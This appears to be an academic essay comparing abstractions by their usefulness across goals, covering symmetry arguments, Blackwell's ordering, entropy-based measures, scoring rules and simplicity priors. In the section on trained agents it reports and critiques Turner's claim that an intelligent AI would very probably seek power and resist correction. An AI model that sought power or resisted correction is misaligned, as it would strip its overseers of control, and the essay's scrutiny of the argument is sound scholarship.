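Suppose a vending machine displays a letter, A or B, and a digit, 1 or 2, and all four displays are equally likely. Naming the letter opens a cabinet from which the agent can take tea, coffee or juice. Naming the digit opens a cabinet that contains only water. The agent can store only one bit, and a wrong answer gets it nothing.

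An agent that stores the letter can always get tea, coffee or juice, and can guess the digit for a 50% chance of water. An agent that stores the digit can always get water, and has a 50% chance of getting whichever other drink it likes. Either agent can also get nothing, by giving an answer it knows to be wrong or one that the machine never displays.

Swapping tea and water in the list of what the digit provides gives certain tea and a 50% chance of water, coffee or juice. The letter provides all of this, plus certain coffee and juice. This illustrates the post's sufficient condition. If some allowed shuffle turns everything abstraction B makes attainable into things abstraction A makes attainable, then A has at least as high an average payoff as B under every measure that the allowed shuffles leave unchanged.

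The proof pairs goals. Take a goal that gives 10 for water, 6 for tea, 2 for coffee, 1 for juice and 0 for nothing. The digit is worth 10 to an agent with this goal, and the letter is worth 6. If we swap the scores of tea and water, the letter is worth 10 and the digit 6. In general, the letter is worth at least as much under the swapped goal as the digit was under the original. A symmetric measure gives both goals the same weight, so the digit can't be worth more than the letter on average.

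Blackwell's theorem requires A to provide everything that B does. The letter doesn't meet this requirement, because it never guarantees water. With symmetry, A only has to provide as much as B after a relabelling, so one can compare many more abstractions.

The same condition ensures that A's best-option share is at least as large as B's if the set of available abstractions is symmetric. This means that for every available abstraction and every allowed shuffle, some available abstraction makes exactly the shuffled outcomes attainable. The vending machine's set isn't symmetric, because no way of using one bit guarantees tea and water but not coffee. Its shares are still easy to count directly.

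The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The post also proves a weaker, necessary condition. If A has at least as high an average payoff as B under every symmetric measure, then any pattern of outcomes that *all* the shuffled versions of B can produce must be a mixture of patterns that shuffled versions of A can produce. The post does not settle cases that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

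### What "three times as likely" means

At the vending machine, one can swap water with tea, with coffee or with juice, so the letter's outcomes contain three copies of the digit's. Using a lemma from Turner and Tadepalli, the post proves that if A's outcomes contain k copies of B's, then under every symmetric measure

P(A is optimal and B is not) ≥ k · P(B is optimal and A is not).

(Each shuffle has to undo itself when repeated and leave the copies made by the others in place. These conditions stop the argument from counting the same goal twice.)

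The formula leaves out goals for which both abstractions are optimal, so it doesn't imply that A is optimal k times as often as B. For example, if the scores of the four drinks and of getting nothing are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the five is the favourite with probability 1/5. The letter is better when the favourite is tea, coffee or juice (probability 3/5), and the digit is better when it is water (probability 1/5). In the remaining fifth of cases, the agent would rather have nothing, and both abstractions are optimal. The letter is therefore three times as likely as the digit to be better, but only twice as likely to be optimal (4/5 compared with 2/5).

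The gap can be arbitrarily wide. If 98% of the weight is on goals that score every outcome equally, and the rest is on goals drawn as above, the ratio in the formula is still 3, but each abstraction is optimal for more than 98% of goals. The post points out that no lower bound above 1 on the ratio of best-option shares can hold for every symmetric measure, because a measure with all its weight on goals that score every outcome equally is also symmetric.

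### Majorities that go round in a circle

Turner and Tadepalli define "most" by counting the permutations of a goal for which B scores higher than A. For abstractions, this count gives the pairwise share. Comparisons based on that share can form cycles, in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The post's example shows that these cycles can occur even under full symmetry.

The world in the example has three states and two actions, so there are six combinations. The measure is uniform over all the ways to assign the scores 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 to them. The agent can choose between three noisy sources of information:

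- Source 1 always identifies state 1, but half of the time it reports state 2 as state 3.
- Source 2 always identifies state 3, but half of the time it reports state 1 as state 2.
- Source 3 always identifies state 2, but half of the time it reports state 3 as state 1.

Source 1 is more useful than source 2 under 30 of the 120 different assignments of the scores, less useful under 28, and equally useful under the other 62. By the same margin, source 2 beats source 3 and source 3 beats source 1.

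The majorities are narrow, but no ranking can agree with all three. Relabelling the states turns each source into either of the others, so all three have exactly the same average payoff. Judging them equal on that basis seems more sensible here than comparing them by majority.

A related problem arises even without a cycle. Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that if most permutations favour B over A and most favour C over B, it doesn't follow that most favour both C over B and B over A. The two majorities may consist of different permutations.

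The problem disappears when the quantity being compared has only two values, such as whether an abstraction is optimal. The post therefore compares abstractions by their total payoff over each orbit, or by how often they are optimal in it. These totals give a consistent order, although it may leave some pairs unranked.

### Choosing an abstraction as seeking power

Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over a measure on goals, of how well an optimal agent could do from then on. For example, suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

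One can treat the message game as two decisions of this sort. The agent first chooses an abstraction, which brings no reward by itself, and then chooses how to act on the messages. Its power after the first choice is the average payoff of the abstraction it chose, and need not involve control over anyone else. According to *Natural Abstraction*, a widely shared preference for an abstraction is therefore a special case of the tendency to seek power. At the vending machine, an agent seeks more power by storing the letter than by storing the digit, because the letter leaves it with more drinks to choose from.

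Because the definition uses an average, a few large gains can also raise power without helping with most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions for this reason. Similarly, with equal weights, the big-and-red bit offers more power than size, colour or parity, but no agent that knows its goal would choose it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies the question in a general decision-theoretic framework and concludes that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. Similarly, if neither of two abstractions provides a shuffled copy of what the other provides, different symmetric measures may favour different ones.

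### What symmetry leaves open

The letter does better than the digit because they play different roles in the world. That difference disappears if goals can score every combination of state and action separately. If the states are also equally likely and the measure doesn't change when we relabel them, then any two partitions with the same group sizes must have the same average payoff and the same best-option share, because relabelling can turn one into the other. Symmetry therefore cannot make size more natural than parity in the four-object world.

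In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe proved an older version of this result, the *ugly duckling theorem*, which is about similarity. Suppose we measure how similar two objects are by counting the properties they share, and treat every possible set of objects as a property. Four objects have 16 such properties, and any two of the objects share exactly four. In terms of partitions, there are seven ways to sort the four objects into two groups, and any two objects are together in three of them. A big red object therefore has as much in common with a small blue one as with a big blue one. The theorem got its name because, by this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. To get the usual judgements of similarity, we have to give some properties more weight than others.

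Symmetry can distinguish between partitions with different group sizes, but the result depends on which symmetry one assumes. Suppose there are four equally likely states and two actions, and compare a 2-2 split with a 3-1 split.

Under one measure, a fair coin determines which action is right in each state. The right action scores 1 and the wrong one 0. In a group of two, the states share a right action half of the time, so the agent is right in 1.5 of them on average. The 2-2 split therefore has an average accuracy of 3/4 = 0.75. In a group of three, the states all share a right action a quarter of the time, and otherwise the agent can be right in two of them, for an average of 0.25 · 3 + 0.75 · 2 = 2.25. The agent is always right about the state on its own, so the 3-1 split has an average accuracy of 3.25/4 = 0.8125.

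Under another measure, the payoff of each action in each state is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In a group of k states, the total payoff of an action then has a standard deviation of √k. The better of the two actions has an expected total of √k/√π, because the expected maximum of two independent Gaussians with mean 0 is their standard deviation divided by √π. The average payoff of a partition is therefore

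[ sum over groups g of √(size of g) ] / (4√π).

The sum is √2 + √2, or about 2.83, for the 2-2 split and √3 + 1, or about 2.73, for the 3-1 split. With more than two actions, the constant changes, but the value is still proportional to the sum of the square roots.

| | 2-2 split | 3-1 split |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff, fair coins | 0.750 | 0.8125 |
| Average payoff, independent Gaussians | 0.399 | 0.385 |
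| Goals for which it is the only best partition, either measure | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The two measures disagree because group size affects them differently. With the coins, an agent that groups two states does no better than if it knew the right action for one and guessed for the other. Adding a third state helps, because one of the two actions must then be right in at least two of them. With Gaussian payoffs, each additional state in a group adds less than the one before, so equal groups are best.

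Neither measure changes when we relabel the states or the actions. The Gaussian measure also stays the same when we shuffle the payoffs across all eight combinations of state and action. The coin measure doesn't, because it guarantees exactly one right action in each state, and a shuffle could leave one state with two right actions and another with none. If we shuffle four 1s and four 0s over the eight combinations, the 3-1 split loses its advantage, and both splits have an average payoff of exactly 0.70. According to *Natural Abstraction*, when all these shuffles are allowed, making the group sizes more equal by moving a state from a larger group to a smaller one never lowers the average payoff.

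The last row of the table covers agents that know their own goals. With two actions and two groups, such an agent should group the states by which action is best. Under both measures, either action is equally likely to be best in each state, independently of the other states. Each of the seven partitions is therefore uniquely best for 1/8 of goals. For the remaining 1/8, the same action is best in every state, and all the partitions tie. So although the two measures differ on the average payoff, under both of them there is no single partition that most agents would use.

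Other symmetric measures break this tie in opposite directions. If all the weight is on goals where exactly one state calls for a different action from the rest, each 3-1 split is best for a quarter of agents, and no 2-2 split is best for anyone. If all the weight is on goals where two states call for each action, each 2-2 split is best for a third of agents, and no 3-1 split is best for anyone. Relabelling states and actions leaves both measures unchanged and never turns one kind of goal into the other, so symmetry doesn't determine how much weight each kind should get.

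### Do orbits avoid the choice of a measure?

Turner and colleagues say that their results do not depend on uncertainty about which reward function an agent will have. This is right in the sense that, for any single reward function, the theorem shows that most of its permutations have a certain property. But if we know that Pac-Man's goal gives the ghost 10 points, we know that he will go left. The other five permutations in the table matter only if we think he might have had one of those goals instead, and then it matters how likely each one is.

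The theorem counts all the permutations of a goal, which together form its orbit, equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives each orbit the counting measure, and that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. Counting the members equally applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Using orbits removes the need to compare goals that aren't permutations of each other, as long as the result is the same for every orbit, which it isn't for the 2-2 and 3-1 splits.

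The count also depends on the list of outcomes. Suppose the vending machine's second cabinet holds ten brands of water, and goals can give each brand its own score. There are now ten outcomes that only the digit guarantees, and still three that only the letter guarantees. If the scores are independent, the digit is more than three times as likely as the letter to be the better thing to store. If every goal has to give all the brands the same score, the letter is more likely to be better, as before. The bottles may be the same in both cases, so someone has to decide whether the brands count as one outcome or ten.

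Finally, one has to choose which shuffles to allow. Allowing fewer makes the conclusion stronger, because more measures satisfy the assumption. For example, the letter has at least as high an average payoff as the digit if the measure doesn't change when tea and water exchange scores, even if shuffles involving coffee or juice would change it. But even this is an assumption about which goals are likely, and it would be false of an agent whose designers wanted it to fetch water.

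### From most permutations to trained agents

The theorems in the 2019 paper cover only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks are not like this and that even superhuman learned behaviour is rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise. They also write that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only without prior information. They acknowledge that in practice designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find a permutation that avoids bad power-seeking.

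The counting argument does not require agents to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the decision-maker, which takes in a reward function and produces an agent that behaves in a certain way. The argument applies if this process is retargetable, meaning that permuting the rewards reliably redirects the trained behaviour from A to B. The simplest form of the argument assumes that every permutation of a possible input is also a possible input. The more general form allows a restricted set of inputs, but requires checking that the permuted inputs it uses stay inside that set.

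Turner and Tadepalli also warn against treating the reward function as the trained agent's goal. Rewards change a neural network during training, which affects how it behaves in new situations, but they don't ensure that it will try to maximise reward outside training. Proving a result for most reward functions therefore doesn't prove it for most of the goals that trained agents will have.

Turner (2022) drew a bolder conclusion in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, writing that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. But getting from "most goals" to "very probably" requires assuming that training is not much more likely to produce the exceptional goals than a uniform draw from each orbit would be. A forecast that AI systems will share an abstraction because most permutations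 of their goals favour it requires the same assumption.

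## Does measuring usefulness in bits avoid choosing among goals?

One could measure how much an agent learns about the world from an abstraction, instead of weighing goals against each other. The usual measure is *mutual information*, the average amount by which a message reduces the agent's Shannon entropy. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty in bits and, like mutual information, is defined without reference to a goal. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a question whose answer the agent already knows has an entropy of zero.

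Measuring usefulness in bits doesn't separate size, colour and parity in the four-object world, because each carries one bit. But it does rank some abstractions that symmetry leaves unranked. With four equally likely states, a 2-2 split carries 1 bit and a 3-1 split carries 0.81 bits. The 2-2 split is also more useful on average for goals with independent Gaussian payoffs, but the 3-1 split is more useful for the fair-coin goals. The ranking by bits therefore matches one set of goals and not the other, although bits are supposed to be independent of goals. This happens because mutual information is itself a weighted sum over decision problems.

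### The goals behind a measure of uncertainty

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes an agent that has to decide whether to send something for review, based on a yes-or-no question such as whether a machine has a fault. An unnecessary review incurs a loss of c and a missed fault incurs a loss of 1 − c, where c is between 0 and 1. If the agent thinks a fault has probability p, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from reviewing and (1 − c)p from not reviewing. These are equal when p = c, so the agent should review when p is above c. Apart from the scale of the losses, c alone determines the agent's goal.

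Blackwell (1953) showed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that, when a question has only two possible answers, a source of information that is at least as good as another for every goal with two actions is also at least as good for every goal with more actions.

An agent that decides optimally has an expected loss of min{c(1 − p), (1 − c)p}. As p increases, the loss rises from zero with a slope of 1 − c until p reaches c, then falls back to zero with a slope of −c, so the slope drops by exactly 1 at the peak.

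Now add up the tents for all thresholds, with a weight w(c) on each:

U(p) = ∫ w(c) · min{ c(1 − p), (1 − c)p } dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

The result is a measure of uncertainty, which is zero when the agent is sure of either answer and positive in between. At any point p, the slope of U falls only because of the goals whose threshold is p, and the rate at which it falls is their weight. Therefore

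w(c) = −U″(c).

This also works in reverse. If a measure of uncertainty is smooth, concave and zero at both ends, differentiating it twice and changing the sign gives the weights it puts on goals. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, trace the underlying theorem to work from 1966, which Mark Schervish later generalised. Schervish's method, introduced in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), covers all proper scoring rules, which are ways of marking forecasts that give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs.

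The best-known proper scoring rule is the quadratic or Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. If we add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", a forecaster who honestly reports p expects a score of 2p(1 − p). Its second derivative is −4 for every p, so every threshold has the same weight.

For Shannon entropy, U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and differentiating twice gives

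w(c) = 1 / [ c(1 − c) ln 2 ].

The constant ln 2 only sets the unit. The rest of the formula gives a threshold of 0.95 about five times as much weight as a threshold of 0.5, and a threshold of 0.99 about 25 times as much. Measuring in bits therefore gives more weight to very cautious goals, where the agent should act only when it is almost certain, and to very bold ones, where it should act on a slight chance.

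*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that these weights are uniform if one measures thresholds in log odds. Each tenfold increase in the odds the agent requires, such as from 1:1 to 10:1 or from 10:1 to 100:1, then gets the same weight. So the quadratic score and Shannon entropy both weight all thresholds equally, but on different scales, much as counting jobs and counting features both gave "equal weights" to goals about the four objects. Shannon's weights also add up to infinity, since there is no limit to the number of tenfold steps, so they form a measure over goals but not a probability distribution. Mutual information stays finite only because the tents become very low near 0 and 1.

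### Two signals that change places

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and an agent can have one of two signals. Signal A reveals the answer 60% of the time and otherwise gives no information. Signal B always gives an answer, which is right 90% of the time.

Signal A removes the whole bit of uncertainty 60% of the time, so it carries 0.60 bits on average. Signal B leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so it carries 0.53 bits. But B reduces quadratic uncertainty more than A does, by 0.32 rather than 0.30 from a starting value of 0.50.

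The difference is larger for particular goals. An agent that only has to guess the answer is right 80% of the time with A and 90% of the time with B. Another agent can either bet on "yes", gaining 1 if right and losing 19 if wrong, or decline. It should bet only if it is more than 95% sure. With A, it knows 30% of the time that the answer is "yes", so it bets in those cases and earns 0.30 on average. With B, it is never more than 90% sure, and betting at 90% would lose 1 on average (0.9 · 1 − 0.1 · 19), so it always declines and earns nothing.

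The table shows how much of the initial uncertainty, or of the expected loss for a single goal, each signal removes. It includes the spherical score, another proper scoring rule, which puts most of its weight on thresholds near one half.

| Measure | Weight on thresholds | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 19 or gain 1 | All at 0.95 | 60% | 0% |
| Shannon entropy | Proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)) | 60% | 53% |
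| Quadratic score | Equal | 60% | 64% |
| Spherical score | Highest at 0.5 | 60% | 68% |
| Plain guess | All at 0.5 | 60% | 80% |

A removes 60% at every threshold, because it either reveals the answer or gives no information. B is better than A for thresholds between 0.25 and 0.75, worse outside that range, and useless below 0.1 or above 0.9. By Blackwell's theorem, neither signal can therefore be a garbling of the other.

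If agents' thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the agents would do better with A and half with B, even though B has a slightly higher average payoff. With Shannon's weights, the share that does better with B depends on where we cut off the extremes. It is 24% if we leave out thresholds below 0.01 and above 0.99, and it approaches zero as we include more of the extreme thresholds.

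Preferring A because it carries more bits also means relying on goals whose confidence threshold for acting is above 90% or below 10%. B is useless for these goals, which contribute about 0.09 of A's 0.60 bits. Without them, B would lead by 0.53 bits to 0.51.

### How common a goal is and how much is at stake

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains what the weights mean for an agent that doesn't yet know which decisions it will face. The weight on a threshold is the probability density of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes. He defines the stakes as the loss from acting wrongly plus the loss from wrongly failing to act. A high weight on 0.95 can therefore mean that decisions with that threshold are common, that they matter a lot, or both.

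The quadratic score is the right one for somebody who will be offered a bet that pays $2, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. For decisions about rain, Levinstein thinks the spherical score is a good approximation, since taking an umbrella or cancelling a picnic usually depends on whether rain is more likely than not. Small probabilities matter more for house fires, as they do under Shannon's weights, because a homeowner who puts the risk at 1% will probably pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%. But there is no practical difference between one in a million and one in ten million, and Shannon's weights would give this tenfold step as much weight as any other, so none of the standard scores fits the homeowner exactly.

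Different questions also need different weights. Levinstein notes that we are much more likely to have to bet on whether it will rain than on whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. If each is equally likely to be true or false, learning either is worth one bit. A measure in bits leaves out how rarely anyone needs to know about the sand, and that rarity is the most obvious reason to think parity is an unnatural thing to remember about an object.

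A single agent's stakes are well defined because one utility function covers all its decisions. But different agents' utilities have no common unit, so the weights depend on how we scale them.

Suppose some agents can bet on "yes" at even odds, gaining or losing 1, and the others, the cautious agents, face the bet that gains 1 or loses 19. The agents with the even bet earn 0.30 on average with signal A and 0.40 with signal B. The cautious agents earn 0.30 on average with A and nothing with B. In these units, A has the higher average payoff across all agents if more than 25% of them are cautious.

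Rescaling the utility functions so that every agent has total stakes of 1 divides the payoffs from the even bet by 2 and those from the cautious bet by 20. The agents with the even bet now get 0.15 from A and 0.20 from B, and the cautious agents get 0.015 from A and nothing from B. A now has the higher average only if more than 77% of the agents are cautious. If half of them are, A has the higher average before rescaling and B has it afterwards, although the agents make the same bets.

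Changing the units can also do the work of changing the weights. If thresholds are spread evenly and every agent has total stakes of 1, the average payoff gives the same ranking as the quadratic score, with B ahead. If we instead set each agent's *smaller* possible loss to 1, cautious and bold agents get much larger stakes, and A is ahead by 0.30 to 0.24. (The best-option share doesn't depend on units. In the example with two kinds of bet, it favours A when more than half of the agents are cautious.)

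### Do evenly spread goals rank partitions by bits?

Mutual information might still be the right summary if some neutral measure over goals led to it. *Natural Abstraction* conjectures in a side note that, under the maximum-entropy distribution over utility functions, agents would presumably prefer information structures in direct proportion to their mutual information with the outcomes. This distribution treats utility functions as directions in space, as before, and makes all directions equally likely. According to a footnote, one can sample these directions by drawing the payoffs independently from the same distribution and rescaling the whole list, but only if the payoff distribution is Gaussian.

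The square-root rule from the previous section lets us check the conjecture in an unstructured world, where a goal can score every combination of state and action separately. Under Gaussian payoffs, a partition's average value is proportional to the sum of the square roots of its group sizes. Rescaling each goal to the same length multiplies every partition's average by the same factor, so the ranking of partitions is the same when goal directions are evenly spread. The post doesn't include this calculation or the comparison that follows.

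Take 100 equally likely states and an agent that can distinguish three groups. It could split the states 80-10-10 or 50-49-1.

| Split | Bits | Sum of square roots (Gaussian payoffs) | Sum of sizes to the power 0.7 (heavier tails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-10-10 | 0.92 | 15.27 | 31.5 |
| 50-49-1 | 1.07 | 15.07 | 31.7 |

The 50-49-1 split carries more bits than the 80-10-10 split but has a lower average payoff under Gaussian goals, so the conjecture is false in this world. The payoffs differ by only about 1%, and the two measures agree whenever moving states from larger groups to smaller ones can turn one split into the other. That isn't possible here, because both the largest and smallest groups in 50-49-1 are smaller than those in 80-10-10. The example doesn't cover worlds in which different actions can lead to the same outcome, where the conjecture would need a separate check.

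The conjecture is close to right, because evenly spread goals do rank partitions by an entropy, although it is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2 rather than Shannon's. This entropy, which is also measured in bits, ranks partitions in the same order as the sum of the square roots of their parts' probabilities. It is 1.22 bits for the 80-10-10 split and 1.18 bits for the 50-49-1 split.

Which entropy matches the ranking by average payoff depends on the distribution of payoffs. The last column of the table uses a heavy-tailed distribution, under which a few combinations of state and action matter far more than the rest. It is a stable distribution with tail exponent α of about 1.43. For stable distributions with α between 1 and 2, the typical size of a sum of k payoffs grows as k^(1/α), so the square roots become powers of 1/α. The 50-49-1 split now has the higher average payoff. As α approaches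 1, the tails get heavier and the ranking approaches the one given by Shannon entropy. In this unstructured world, ranking partitions by Shannon bits therefore amounts to assuming that most of what an agent cares about is concentrated in a few extreme payoffs. All of these measures are symmetric, so we can't use symmetry to choose among them.

### Ranking more signals by admitting fewer goals

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to require agreement only within a smaller class of goals. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that requiring one source of information to be better for all decision problems is too strict a basis for comparison.

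For example, suppose one thermometer has an error of up to 1 degree and another has an error of up to 1.5 degrees, with all errors in each range equally likely. The first is more accurate, but Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank it above the second, because adding noise to its readings can't reproduce the second's pattern of errors. The less accurate thermometer is therefore better for at least one goal.

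One such goal is guessing whether the temperature, rounded down to a whole degree, is even or odd. Assume that all temperatures over a wide range are equally likely. A reading from the first thermometer narrows the temperature down to an interval two degrees wide. Exactly half of any such interval is even, so the agent is right only 50% of the time. The second thermometer leaves an interval three degrees wide, which usually contains more of one kind than the other, and the agent is right about 58% of the time. (If the second thermometer's error were up to 2 degrees, one could imitate it by adding or subtracting 1 degree from the first one's readings at random, and no goal would favour it.)

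Lehmann restricted the comparison to *monotone* problems, in which the best action moves in only one direction as the quantity of interest increases. Setting the heating is a monotone problem, since a warmer room never needs more heat. The more accurate thermometer is at least as good for every goal of this kind, however we weight those goals. A review of *Comparing location experiments* (1988) describes the class of decision rules as including most of those that arise in interesting statistical problems while excluding cases that cannot be compared.

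This is progress, but it works by leaving out goals like parity. It also requires the states to have an order. Temperatures have one, but the four objects don't. If we listed the two even-parity objects first, parity would be a monotone question and at least one of size and colour would not. Weber (2010) similarly ranks more yes-or-no signals than Blackwell's theorem does by considering only a class of "balanced" decision problems.

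*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) describes a class of investors whose choices rank all sources of information by bits. These investors can buy information before they invest. No possible gain would make them accept any chance of losing everything, and their aversion to risking a given share of their wealth doesn't fall as they get richer. Before they receive new information, none of the available investments has a positive expected profit.

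The least risk-averse member of this class is an investor with logarithmic utility, who values every doubling of wealth equally. Suppose this investor can bet any amount on "yes" or "no" at even odds. Signal A reveals the answer 60% of the time, and the investor then bets everything and doubles their wealth, for an average of 0.60 doublings. With signal B, the investor does best by betting 90% of their wealth on the answer B gives and 10% on the other. This multiplies their wealth by 1.8 nine times out of ten and by 0.2 otherwise, for an average of 0.53 doublings. These averages equal the number of bits each signal provides. The investor would pay up to 34% of their wealth for A and 31% for B, and nobody else in the class with the same wealth would pay more for either.

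Cabrales and colleagues rank signal A above signal B if everyone in the class would refuse B at any price at which everyone would refuse A. The order therefore compares the highest price that *anyone* in the class would pay. It doesn't hold for each investor separately, though their abstract can be read that way. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility can only bet a fixed tenth of their wealth, at even odds, on "yes". This investor would pay up to 3.8% of their wealth for B but only 2.9% for A, even though A carries more bits. A claim about natural abstractions would need most investors to choose the signal with more bits, and the theorem doesn't show that they would.

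Certainty also has a special role in this class of investors and investments. Cabrales and colleagues prove that two conditions together pick out the class from a broader family. The first is that nobody invests without new information. The second is that, for each investor, there is some set of investments offering a possible gain in every state with which a signal is worthless unless it sometimes reveals the state for certain. Of signals A and B, only A ever does this. A follow-up by the same economists, *The Appeal of Information Transactions* (2013), ranks purchases of information together with their prices. Its index uses relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two sets of beliefs are, instead of the fall in entropy.

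Even for these investors, the ranking depends on their prior beliefs, and Cabrales and colleagues prove that no numerical ranking of this kind can hold for all priors. In the example with four objects, if 99% of objects are big and half are red, learning the size is worth 0.08 bits and learning the colour is worth 1 bit. If 99% are red and half are big, the values are swapped. Blackwell's order is the same in both cases, but it doesn't rank size against colour.

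## Does favouring simple goals settle which abstractions are natural?

Symmetry leaves size, colour and parity tied in the four-object world, and counting bits doesn't separate them either. But guessing an object's parity seems an odder goal than guessing its size, perhaps because it takes longer to explain. A *simplicity prior* is a measure over goals that builds on this intuition. One chooses a language in which descriptions are strings of zeros and ones, and gives each goal the weight

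w(goal) = 2^(−K(goal)),

where K(goal) is the length in bits of its shortest description. Every additional bit halves the weight. The total is at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another, so one can rescale the weights into a probability distribution.

Besides breaking ties, favouring simple goals fits the fact that real agents have limited memory. A goal that gave each of a billion outcomes an unrelated score would require the agent to store a billion numbers. Sufficiently complicated goals must also get little total weight under any probability distribution over goals that one can write down. Only finitely many goals have descriptions of n bits or fewer, so the total weight of the longer ones approaches zero as n grows. But this is true whatever language the goals are described in, so it doesn't determine which goals have short descriptions.

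### Words for colour and words for parity

Suppose a language has words for size and colour but not for parity, which has to be described as "whether the size and colour digits match". This description is one bit longer, so the goal of guessing parity gets half the weight of guessing size or colour. The weights are then 0.4 for size, 0.4 for colour and 0.2 for parity. An agent that stores a feature with weight p is right with probability 1/2 + p/2, so an agent that stores parity is the least likely to be right.

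Now suppose another language has words for size and parity, with matching parity written as 1. An object is red exactly when its size and parity digits match, so its speakers can describe colour as "whether the size and parity digits match", and it is now the description of colour that needs the extra bit.

| What the agent stores | Weight of its goal (words for size and colour) | Average payoff | Weight of its goal (words for size and parity) | Average payoff |
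|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Colour | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Parity | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Whether it is big and red | none | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |

The big-and-red compromise still has the highest average payoff in both languages.

Changing the language has the same effect as swapping the small red object with the small blue one, which turns colour into parity and leaves size alone. A symmetric measure stays the same under this swap, while the simplicity prior changes. Whether the prior favours colour or parity depends entirely on the language we started with.

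The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point about prediction with an invented word. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. *Bleen* is the reverse. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds found after the date. We can't reject "grue" just because its definition is complicated and mentions a date, since someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before the date, and bleen otherwise". If we replace "big" with "observed before the date" and "red" with "green" in the four-object world, parity becomes grue.

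Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better *entrenched*, meaning people have used it successfully in many past predictions. That gives us a reason to keep using it, but it doesn't show that a different kind of agent would have started with the same words.

Assuming that simple goals are more common doesn't rule out any weights until somebody fixes the language for describing goals. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that one can read any probability distribution as a preference for simplicity by giving an item with probability p a code of about log₂(1/p) bits. For example, the weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 that made size look natural correspond roughly to codes of one, three and five bits.

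### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual response is to use a *universal* language, one in which it is possible to write any computer program. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its *Kolmogorov complexity*. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This holds because putting a V-interpreter written in U in front of the shortest program for x in V gives a program for x in U. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

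Because the weights are powers of 2, a constant of 10 bits means that a goal's weight can differ between the two languages by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. One goal may get shorter while another gets longer, so the ratio of their weights can change by a factor of about a million. The theorem therefore guarantees the same order in both languages only for goals whose lengths in one language differ by more than 20 bits, where one goal has over a million times the weight of the other. Size, colour and parity are all too short for their lengths to differ by that much, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

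The constant matters less in prediction. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program can generate the sequence being predicted, the maximum number of mistakes depends on the length of the shortest such program, so changing the language changes that maximum only by a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) therefore argues that the choice of language matters only for short sequences, and that putting existing knowledge in front of the data largely avoids the problem.

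Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is less reassured. If we fix two languages and let the sequence grow, the complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the two complexities can differ by any amount. A claim about most agents resembles the second case, because the goals we want to compare, such as guessing the colour and guessing the parity, have a fixed length.

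### How bad a universal language can be

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied what happens when an agent acts on a simplicity prior. Their agent, AIXI, is a theoretical model with unlimited computing power. It starts with such a prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

In one construction, Leike and Hutter choose a policy and imagine an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, its reward drops to zero forever. In a suitable universal language, this environment has such a short description that the agent never risks deviating, unless it expects the policy to bring almost no reward anyway. The agent never discovers its mistake, because the environment looks normal as long as it obeys. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*.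 With a policy that predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly, such a prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing.

One proposed measure of intelligence is the average reward that an agent would earn across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. This score also depends on the universal language used to measure simplicity. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal language brings the score arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for prediction.

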